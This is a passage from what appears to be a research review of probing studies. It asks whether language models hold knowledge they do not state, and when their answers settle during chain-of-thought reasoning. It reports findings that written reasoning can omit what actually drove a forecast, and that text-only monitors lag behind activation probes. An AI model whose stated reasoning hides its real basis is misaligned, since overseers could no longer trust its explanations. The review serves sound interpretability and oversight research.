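However, many properties other than truth satisfy the same logic. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the question. For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question contains a number and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ always gives one probability of 1 and one of 0, so its loss is zero even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

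The property the probe finds therefore depends on what is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and applied the method to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The method's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, and many runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the method found her opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this weakness to the assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

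I would expect this to be hard to fix with more logic, since a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

 Farquhar and colleagues make a similar prediction about future label-free methods.

### Right answers that a model does not give

With labels, researchers at least choose which property the probe looks for. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use them to test whether models have facts they fail to produce. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If Ω is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$ to question $q$, and $S$ is some way of scoring answers, then

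$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\bigr]$$

which is the share of pairs that $S$ puts in the right order. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, including P(True). The internal score comes from a logistic probe on the activations for a question and a candidate answer. Hidden knowledge exists if the probe's $K$ is significantly higher than that of every external score.

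The study covers about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, whose answers are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe beats every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its $K$ is on average 40 per cent higher than the best external score's, ranging from 14 per cent higher in Llama to 57 per cent higher in Gemma.

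One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's candidates include two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Score | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Probability, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
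| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

Gemma gives the wrong answer, "BMW", a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, a log-probability margin of about 4.1. The probe on its activations still ranks the answers perfectly, so a model can prefer a wrong answer by a wide margin while its activations favour another. However, the probe gives the best answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of only 0.465, which would classify it as more likely wrong than right.

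Gemma never produced the correct answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. This happens in 9 per cent of questions. Luck can't explain it, since the spouse questions have more than 200 distinct candidates on average.

The wording of the answers might explain part of it. The right answers in the probe's training data match the wording of the public database Wikidata exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random and often produces odd text. The correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues added also use Wikidata's wording. A probe that partly detects clean, standard names would score these answers above garbled candidates, but detecting clean names would not help it score them above wrong names that are also clean.

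Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use, mainly because the correct answer can be missing from the model's 1,000 samples. Choosing the sample that the probe scores highest gives an accuracy of 23.7 per cent, against 21.2 for the model's default answer and 22.3 for the most probable sample. If the correct answer were always among the candidates, the probe would reach 32.0 per cent.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, study answers that a model rarely produces. They sample 30 answers per question and use a probe to choose one. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. The probe chose Blaenavon. The table gives the percentage accuracy on TriviaQA of different ways of choosing an answer.

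| Questions | Random sample | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly right | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right at least once | 15 | 0 | 53 |

The most frequent answer scores 0 in this group by definition, so a random sample is a fairer comparison for the probe's score of 53. The probe still does far better than a random sample. But it also picks wrong answers to many questions in the mostly right group, so the overall gain is only 4 points. In the version of Mistral-7B without instruction training, the probe scores 62, slightly below the 65 for the most frequent answer.

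Orgad and colleagues also train probes to predict the distribution of the 30 answers, which comes closer to commitment strength. On TriviaQA, these probes detect questions that get many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model keeps repeating one wrong answer. Widely varying answers seem to be much easier to detect from the activations than a consistent error.

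### Confidence in a forecasting model

Forecasting requires a model to weigh evidence as well as recall facts. Sarfati and colleagues study Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. It receives a question, usually with several news articles, and writes its reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer is right. The model is overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 50 per cent but an accuracy of about 37 per cent. When an article mentions the correct answer, accuracy is at least 86 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent otherwise.

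Stated confidence is also a poor measure of how stable the answers are. As the sampling temperature rises from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of runs that agree with the most common answer falls from 66 to 30 per cent, but average stated confidence stays near 50.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a forecast would prove correct, at all 36 layers and at seven positions from the start to the end of the reasoning, with three pooling methods. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that reads up to the end of the reasoning. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

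| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the forecasting model, the probe improves calibration but not ranking. When the model states a confidence of 0.93, it is right 70 per cent of the time, and at 0.75 it is right 44 per cent of the time. Rescaling the stated numbers could probably correct much of this overconfidence without access to activations, so the probe's lower expected calibration error is weak evidence that the model has knowledge it does not state. The probe remains better calibrated on sports questions and on questions from Al Jazeera, which differ from its training data.

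GLM-4.5-Air gives better evidence because its probe also ranks forecasts better. The probe's lead in AUROC is 0.11 even after the researchers remove traces that state a probability midway. In a similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash, using only traces that don't reveal the answer early, the lead is 0.055, which is compatible with zero.

In a separate test on competition mathematics, a probe on the original Qwen3-8B reaches an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.75 for the model's token probabilities. After the model is trained for better calibration, the probe still ranks answers better (AUROC 0.93 against 0.87), but rescaled stated confidence has a slightly lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143). Probes trained on random labels or shuffled activations do no better than chance, so the mathematics result does not come from the probe's capacity to memorise.

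### Evidence that the reasoning leaves out

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the forecasting model's written reasons reflect what moved its forecast by removing one news article at a time and rerunning the model. They averaged the stated probability over three runs per prompt and compared the wording of the reasoning with and without the article. Because wording also varies between runs of the same prompt, they counted the reasoning as changed only if the new traces resembled the originals less than the originals resembled one another.

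Across 1,303 removals, the change in the forecast correlated with the change in the reasoning at only 0.22. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23 per cent) the reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation.

A probe on layer 20 tracks the forecasts more closely. The size of its shift correlates with the size of the forecast's shift at 0.57. It correctly predicts whether the forecast goes up or down in 84 per cent of all cases, and in 78.5 per cent of the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change. The 0.57 correlation is not directly comparable with the 0.22, because it also covers 489 cases in which the researchers added a fabricated article, while the 0.22 covers only removals.

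The 23 per cent is also less certain than it looks. If stated probabilities typically vary by 0.1 between runs of the same prompt, chance alone makes the difference between two three-run averages vary by about 0.08. Some of the 460 shifts may therefore be due to chance rather than the missing article, and in those cases we would not expect the reasoning to change. The comparison also measures similarity of wording, so it can miss a change to one important sentence.

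Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which overstates the result. The model's output includes its new probability, so neither the forecast nor the change is hidden. The reasoning omits the article's influence, but the probe can't identify the article either, and researchers know which one mattered because they removed it.

The model disclosed its use of fabricated evidence much more often. In 81.2 per cent of the 489 questions, it adopted the false article's claim and cited the article, while in only 2.5 per cent it adopted the claim without mentioning the source. More generally, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own answers predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models that gave the same answers.

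### Forecasts made before any reasoning

If the reasoning only partly reflects what influenced a forecast, the model may have settled on the forecast earlier. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B by inserting an empty reasoning block, which forced the model to answer at once. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning for 67 per cent of questions on the main test set, 64 per cent on a set of later news questions, and 56 per cent on a still newer set that comes with almost no articles. Stated confidence also barely depends on reasoning, with correlations of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.78 on the three sets between answers given with and without it.

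Most forecasts are therefore in place before the reasoning starts, but a third or more are not. Reasoning mainly concentrates probability on the leading candidate and raises accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test set. When the forced answer is wrong, reasoning corrects it in 4 per cent of cases and ends with the same wrong answer in 72 per cent.

In most of these failures, the correct answer is missing from the candidates that the forced pass produces. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. The Volvo example gives some reason to doubt this, because Gemma's activations favoured an answer that its outputs almost never contained. A probe that scores the correct forecast against the model's candidates could show whether the model lacks the knowledge or holds it without stating it.

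The forced pass still gives a useful measure of how settled a forecast is. Sarfati and colleagues compute the entropy of the candidate answers, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. On the third of questions with the lowest entropy, accuracy is 54 per cent without reasoning and 56 per cent with it. On the third with the highest entropy, it is 9 per cent without reasoning and 13 per cent with it. A classifier that uses the entropy and similar features to decide when to skip the reasoning cuts the number of generated tokens by 30 to 47 per cent, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

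### Does a probe find knowledge or supply it?

For individual facts, it is easy to rule out that a probe trained on correct answers contributed some of the knowledge it appears to find. Gekhman and colleagues kept test questions out of the training data and, for marriages, also made sure that the same couple didn't appear in both sets with the partners swapped. A linear probe with a few thousand weights can't work out the spouses of people who weren't in its training data, so that information must come from the model.

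However, the probe does supply a criterion, because it is trained on labels to find the combination of information in the activations that best matches the truth. The model may never use that combination. For example, Gemma's activations might contain the facts that the B58 is a bus and that Volvo Buses makes buses, without anything in Gemma connecting the two. The probe could then rank the answers correctly by combining them.

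Villuri and colleagues separate some of these contributions in a test of logic. A model with 0.6 billion parameters is asked whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and it answers yes on all 1,200 trials, half of which are invalid. A probe separates valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. A probe without the premises still reaches 0.82, so much of the score comes from how plausible the conclusions look. But when the invalid conclusions use the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the score without premises drops to 0.59 while the score with premises stays at 0.92, so the activations must contain some information about the logic. Most of this information is also visible in the model's output, since the AUROC of the probe with premises is only 0.076 higher than that of the yes/no margin. The margin always favours yes, but more strongly for valid conclusions,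 so a different cut-off would recover much of the apparently hidden knowledge.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) rely much more on labels in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They take activations from a model's reasoning trace, insert them one at a time into a run that has to answer directly, and record which ones lead to the correct answer. They then use the successful and unsuccessful activations to build a direction for each question. Turning the direct run's last activation vector towards that direction raises the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B across 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary reasoning. It also produces the right answer to 64 per cent of the questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning.

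The researchers need the correct answer to build each direction, so the result may be weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. On a multiple-choice question, a search through the activations of a long trace may well find some that push the model towards the right letter, even if the model had no reason to prefer it. Averaging the directions within a task removes the benefit, and accuracy returns to 46 per cent. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict the direction from the question alone, but this did not improve accuracy. The result is more impressive on free-form arithmetic, where pushing the model towards one of a few letters is not enough.

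Ashuach and colleagues' comparison with a second model's activations doesn't settle whether a model holds a fact. Both models may hold it, so equal performance would not show that either lacks it.

A stricter test of knowledge would check whether the model can use the fact to answer other questions. If Gemma knows who makes the B58, that should affect how it answers when asked whether the B58 is a bus or whether BMW sells it. Gekhman and colleagues leave related facts out of their definition of knowledge and test each fact with only one wording of the question. It is therefore safer to say, based on their probe, that the model "encodes" a fact than that it "knows" it.

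## When an answer settles during reasoning

Eternis-Forecaster 32B had settled on most of its forecasts before it wrote any reasoning. Forecasting may be unusual, though, because reasoning can't supply a missing news report. A model that adds four numbers or solves a logic puzzle may need its written steps to reach any answer.

### Margin, settling point and lead

Zhang and colleagues give exact definitions for questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and call the result a finite-answer theory. If $W(a)$ is the set of wordings they list for answer $a$, such as "Verdict: yes", the score of that answer and the margin at token $t$ are

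$$S_t(a) = \log \sum_{y \in W(a)} P(y \mid \text{text up to } t), \qquad \delta_t = S_t(\text{yes}) - S_t(\text{no})$$

The margin is positive when yes leads and negative when no leads. Let $T$ be the token at which the model first states an answer, $a^*$ the answer it states, and $a_t$ the leading answer at token $t$. The settling point is

$$\tau = \min\{\,t < T : a_t = a^*,\ |\delta_t| \ge 2,\ \text{and } a_s = a^* \text{ for all } t \le s < T\,\}$$

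and the lead is $L = T - \tau$. The threshold of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 for the leading answer, so a narrow lead doesn't count.

| Token | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in run A | −1.0 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | states "yes" |
| Margin in run B | −1.0 | 0.6 | 2.3 | −0.5 | states "yes" |

In run A, "yes" moves ahead at token 20, but only by 0.6. Its margin passes 2 at token 30 and it stays ahead from then on, so the settling point is 30 and the lead is 50 − 30 = 20 tokens. The dip to 1.9 doesn't matter, because the margin has to reach the threshold only once. In run B, "no" moves ahead at token 40, so the earlier peak no longer counts. These four measurements show no settling point for run B, although it ends with the same answer. If its margin then climbed to 2.5 at token 45, the answer would settle there, with a lead of 5 tokens.

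The answer had settled by token 30 in one run and not in the other, but the two runs are identical up to that token, so the settling point can only be found afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues measured when an answer settles in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using 352 arithmetic questions. Most ask whether the sum of four numbers is even. For these, the model fills in a template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict. The rest ask whether a + b is greater than c + d.

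| Questions | Token at which the model states its answer | Mean lead | Mean lead in a stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sum, standard prompt | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even sum, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even sum, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The mean leads in the main experiment range from 17 to 31 tokens, and they stay between 14 and 21 when the threshold rises from 2 to 8. But a reader could already see the answer during part of this lead, because the template has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, and the program that looks for the stated answer ignores that line. The median lead on the even-sum questions is 9 or 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the total to the verdict, so in a typical run the answer seems to settle about when the model works out the total. The stricter rerun,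 which controls the output format more tightly, has leads of about four tokens, close to the distance from "even" or "odd" to the verdict. If its template kept that line, a reader would have known the answer by the time the margin showed it.

Answers to the comparison questions settle after only five or six tokens, probably before the model has finished the first sum. The rough size of the numbers is often enough to determine which side is larger, while whether a sum is even depends on exact digits. This would also explain why the model gets only 84 per cent of the comparisons right but all of the even-sum questions.

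The margin follows the model's eventual answer even when that answer is wrong. Of the ten comparison questions the model gets wrong, eight have a settling point, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens. The final margin in these eight runs averages 6.2, against 13.8 in the runs that end correctly, and the leading answer changes more often during the run. Eight runs are too few to generalise from, but a margin of 6.2 still corresponds to odds of about 500 to 1 in favour of a wrong answer.

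A wide margin at the start can also be a poor guide to the final answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that runs during the response and stops as soon as the margin reaches 2 and the last few readings agree. On the even-sum questions it usually stopped at the first or second token, and the answer it picked matched the eventual one 51 or 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. On the comparisons the match rate was 95 per cent. Rules tuned on separate runs reached 97 to 100 per cent on the even-sum questions, but they all waited until at least 65 per cent of the response was complete. That point is easy to judge only when the response has a fixed format.

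The margin can be computed from output probabilities, but a linear regression can also estimate it from the last token's activation vector at layer 21 of 36. The estimates correlate with the true margin at 0.93 to 0.96 when the training and test questions use the same prompt. The correlation falls to 0.44 when the regression is trained on the other even-sum prompts and tested on the reworded one. Steering along a direction found by such a regression moved the margin by about 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.6, and changed none of the stated answers.

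### Easy recall and hard science

Reasoning models usually write traces much longer than templates of forty or fifty tokens. Boppana and colleagues study full traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. Their four-option questions come from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics.

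At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues predict the model's final answer with a probe on the activations so far, with forced answering, and with a monitor. The monitor is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that sees only the text so far and either names the option the text is leading to or outputs "N/A". When the probe and forced answering predict the final answer long before the monitor can, the trace reads like open deliberation although its outcome is already predictable. They call such reasoning performative, but say they don't mean to accuse the model of deception.

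Probes that read a single token failed to predict the model's final answer. Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, the best one was right 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. An attention probe reached 88 per cent. A single-token probe has to find the answer in whichever token it receives, and most tokens in a long trace, such as a comma or a digit in a side calculation, probably don't carry it. The attention probe also has more capacity to find patterns of its own, but the same kind of probe trained on random labels reached only 28 per cent.

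Boppana and colleagues compare the two kinds of question by measuring how fast each method's accuracy rises over the trace and taking the difference between the slopes. Suppose the monitor's accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.95 while the probe's rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The slopes over the whole trace are 0.55 and 0.15, so the difference is 0.40. If both accuracies rise by the same amount, the difference is 0.

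| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows a very large contrast between easy and hard questions. On recall questions, its answer is mostly predictable from the activations at the start, but from the text only later. On hard science questions, the activations and the text become informative at the same time. The contrast is much weaker in GPT-OSS, where the hard questions still score more than half as high as the easy ones.

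A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score a difference of 0, so a 0 doesn't mean that the two do equally well. On GPQA, the probe and forced answering do stay somewhat ahead of the monitor. The monitor is also at a disadvantage because its prompt tells it to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, while the other two methods always pick an option. This must account for some of the early gap on MMLU, but it can't explain the contrast between MMLU and GPQA, because the prompt is the same for both. The probe's training, which used only MMLU questions, can't explain the contrast either, because forced answering needs no training and gives nearly the same result.

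Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, since a small model may have to work out an answer that a large one recalls from memory. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU analysis on four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The best probe's average accuracy was 55 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 73 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 itself. In the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

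Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate these averages. The first is for a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gives one option more than 90 per cent before the reasoning begins, yet the model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's output stays the same. The second is for a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. As in run B, the probe's output reaches a high peak before a reversal, here 90 per cent for the Python 2 answer. At step 38 the reasoning identifies the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switch to another option.

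Such reversals are rare enough on easy questions that a model can stop early with little loss of accuracy. If DeepSeek-R1 stops as soon as the probe reaches 95 per cent confidence and the probe's choice becomes the answer, it writes 68 per cent fewer tokens on MMLU and keeps 97 per cent of its accuracy. On GPQA, the same rule reduces tokens by 33 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

### Backtracking

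Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me reconsider". If a model wrote them just as often when its answer had settled, they would be poor evidence that it was still deciding. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step at which DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself, had a new insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. They then selected the 215 of 522 MMLU traces in which the probe stayed at 90 per cent or higher throughout.

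These confident traces contain 0.020 apparent changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS shows a similar difference, 0.053 against 0.096. Apparent changes of mind are about twice as common when the answer is open, which is some evidence that they reflect real uncertainty. According to the paper's abstract, they occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's output. The rates don't support that, since confident traces still contain about half as many per step.

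The timing is less clear. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations are twice as common in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe's output as elsewhere. The pattern does not hold on GPQA, and the results change with the length of the window. A "Wait" is weak evidence about the whole trace and weaker evidence that the leading answer is changing at that moment.

### The commitment boundary

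Multiple-choice questions allow a model to lean towards an option before it has worked anything out. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, include problems with open answers and look for the sentence that makes the difference. They cut the trace after every sentence, force an answer, and record the model's confidence $p_i$ in the answer it gives after sentence $i$, based on the probability of its first token. The boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

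$$i^* = \underset{i \ge 1}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If the confidence is 0.20 without reasoning and 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first four sentences, the rises are 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.02, and the boundary is the third sentence.

The largest rise in confidence in a gpt-oss-20b trace is typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence of a sharp transition. The comparison is needed because every trace has a largest rise, and therefore a boundary, even if confidence grows slowly. The leading answer nearly always stays the same after the boundary, although the formula doesn't require it to. In many traces, the model gives one or more other answers with fairly high confidence before the boundary and later drops them. These traces average 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that go straight to the final answer. When the model solves the same problem several times,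 it tends to try the same wrong answers, so these answers probably depend more on the problem than on chance.

The boundary's position depends mainly on the model. On logic puzzles, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems, it often comes after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens in gemma-4-26B and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than difficulty, but Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty has a strong effect.

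The choice of traces could account for much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues exclude every question the model answers correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raises the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looked most performative on questions it could answer correctly without reasoning, so removing such questions narrows the range of difficulty. It also makes the average boundary later than it would be over all questions, because the boundary would be at sentence 0 whenever the model had the right answer from the start. Requiring confidence in the correct answer to rise by at least 0.5 should also remove most traces that end in a wrong answer. The study can therefore show when models settle on an answer in traces where reasoning helps, but it provides little evidence about how early they settle on wrong answers.

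To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They changed a random share of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction, then forced the model to give a new answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only the part after the boundary.

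| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, corrupted before the boundary | Same answer, corrupted after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the first condition also removes the later text, in which the model might have caught an error. The later text adds little when the model writes it undisturbed, but tampering with it can overturn the answer. When half of its numbers are wrong, the model changes its answer in 28 per cent of cases, even though the original derivation is intact. Scalena and colleagues' term for this text, "epiphenomenal", is therefore too strong, since it means a by-product with no effects of its own. In the terms used here, the answer after the boundary is stable but not entirely firm.

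Scalena and colleagues found that sentences with a word such as "wait" or "but" among their first three words are about as common after the boundary as before it in the same trace. This seems to conflict with the results on backtracking, but Boppana and colleagues compared whole responses and asked their monitor to mark only real changes of direction. A model may use the same words when checking an answer as when looking for one.

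Forcing the model to answer after every sentence is too slow for ordinary use, so Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to recognise from recent activations whether the model has no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. After two "final" readings in a row, the probe signals that the answer has settled. The results below are for new problems from MATH-500, which also supplied the probe's training data.

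| Model | Too early | Never | At the exact sentence | Median delay, as a share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| gemma-4-26B | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |

For two of the three models, the probe seldom fires early and never misses, but it usually fires well after the boundary. When the probe is used to stop a trace early, this delay only wastes tokens. The delay matters more for catching an answer at the moment it settles, and a monitor that reads the text would also have had the extra sentences to work with by the time the probe fires. The probe works usefully well on other kinds of problems without retraining, though false alarms reach about 20 per cent on some.

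### Answers that stay open until the last step

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, find that an answer becomes readable only when the reasoning is nearly over. For each layer, they train a small network to predict the final answer from the activation vector at one token. They apply these networks to twelve tasks in Qwen3-32B and in a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on those tasks. In one task, the model gets a string of digits and must say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. In another, it gets a list of connections between points and must say whether two of the points lie on the same loop.

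On the counting task, the probe's output stays at chance until the model counts the last digit. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability it gives the eventual answer rises from 0.51 just before that digit to 0.97 just after, and in Qwen3-32B it rises from 0.51 to 0.94. On the loop task, the answer appears in the probe's output only once the model has written out a complete path or loop.

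This makes sense, because whether a count is even can change with every digit, so anyone who counts in order can't know the answer before the last one. A probe could read the answer earlier only if the model had already done the whole count internally, and the models do little better than chance when they have to answer without reasoning. Xu and colleagues find early signals on commonsense and MMLU questions, where the probe's accuracy jumps within the first few tokens. They call these signals a rough gist, because the early reading is less accurate than the answer the model gives when it skips reasoning. Even so, Qwen3-32B loses almost no accuracy if it skips its reasoning whenever the probe is confident within the first five tokens. It then skips reasoning on 16 per cent of the commonsense questions, 12 per cent of MMLU, 1 per cent of GPQA and none of the counting questions.

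Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask a different question, namely which steps the answer depends on. They corrupt one step, delete all the steps after it, and measure how much the margin of the correct answer over its nearest rival shrinks:

$$\text{drop} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

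If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the drop is 75 per cent. The "reasoning horizon" is the step whose corruption causes the largest average drop, and Ye and colleagues place it 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the trace. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on matching brackets, simple logic and school mathematics. The positions for individual models and tasks vary more widely, from 63 to 100 per cent. On the logic task, two of the three models have their horizon at the last step, so no useless text follows it.

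Ye and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the method. Corrupting step 3 leaves two earlier steps intact, while corrupting step 10 leaves nine, which may be enough to reach the right answer. A small drop late in the trace could therefore mean either that the model doesn't use late steps or that the earlier ones had already determined the answer. One result avoids this problem. Gemma-2-9B gets 99 per cent of the logic questions right, and corrupting its reasoning increases the margin of the correct answer by about half on average, so its answer on this task doesn't seem to rely on the written steps.

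### Why the results differ

The task probably explains most of the difference between early and late settling, since a model can recall some answers at once but has to work others out. Both patterns appear within single studies. Xu and colleagues find early signals on MMLU and late ones on counting. Zhang and colleagues find the same kind of difference between even-sum and comparison questions, even though the model, template and method are nearly identical.

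An answer can also be available early because it is tempting. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Allowing it up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning hardly helped. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read the preference just before the recommendation. It answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended with walking and in 5 of 6 that ended with driving, compared with 17 per cent on unrelated text. Walking may be Qwen's default, which a few runs overturn at the last moment. The evidence for this is weak, because only six driving runs were tested and the second model detected "walk" in only 11 of 16 cases even when its input included the recommendation itself.

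Models also differ. Larger ones recall more, and training may teach one family to keep checking its answers for much longer than another. That extra checking would put the boundary earlier as a share of the trace, even if both families found the answer after the same number of tokens.

The choice of definition also affects where an answer appears to settle. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question, and its probability for the eventual answer is 0.40 without reasoning and 0.55, 0.60, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90 after the five sentences of its trace. The eventual answer leads from the first sentence onwards. The third sentence brings the largest rise, so it is the commitment boundary. With a threshold of 0.88, the answer settles only at the fifth sentence. The reasoning horizon could be at any sentence, because it depends on what happens when someone corrupts the text. If the probability had jumped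 from 0.40 to 0.90 in one sentence, the first three measures would have agreed. Scalena and colleagues find mostly such jumps, so the choice of definition may matter less for their traces than for ones in which the probability rises gradually.

Xu and colleagues' probe may miss answers that an attention probe would find, because it reads one token at a time, the approach that failed on DeepSeek-R1's long traces. That can't explain the counting task, where the model has no answer for a probe to find, but it could make recalled answers look vaguer than they are. Jo cites a probe by Cox and colleagues (2026) that reads the final answer from the last token before the reasoning starts, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most of their tasks. Esakkiraja and colleagues report something similar for a model's choice to call a tool. A reading taken just before the answer appears is harder to interpret, because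 the probe may only be detecting the words the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises this objection against this whole line of work.

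## Whether a readable answer is a decision

Suppose a probe reads "yes" from a model's activations halfway through its reasoning, and the model later answers yes. For that early "yes" to be a decision as well as a correct prediction, the model should keep preferring yes from that point on, and the activations the probe reads should help cause the answer.

The probe may also be detecting only the words that come next. A model working out whether 2,047 is prime might write "Suppose it is prime. Then 23 should not divide it." Just before the word "prime", the activations must contain information about that word, whether the model goes on to answer yes or no.

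### Two probes at the same position

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, from November 2026, separates these signals by training two probes on the same activations. One predicts the option the model will mention next, and the other predicts its final answer. The main test uses DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles in which the model picks one of several candidates, for example by following a chain of rules. Each candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random position, so no surface cue identifies the right one. Qwen3.5-4B solves 98.7 per cent of the puzzles when it writes out its reasoning.

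The probes read activations at the token just before the model first mentions a wrong candidate. They are used only on traces in which the model has not yet mentioned the correct answer but eventually gives it, so the next candidate it mentions always differs from its final answer.

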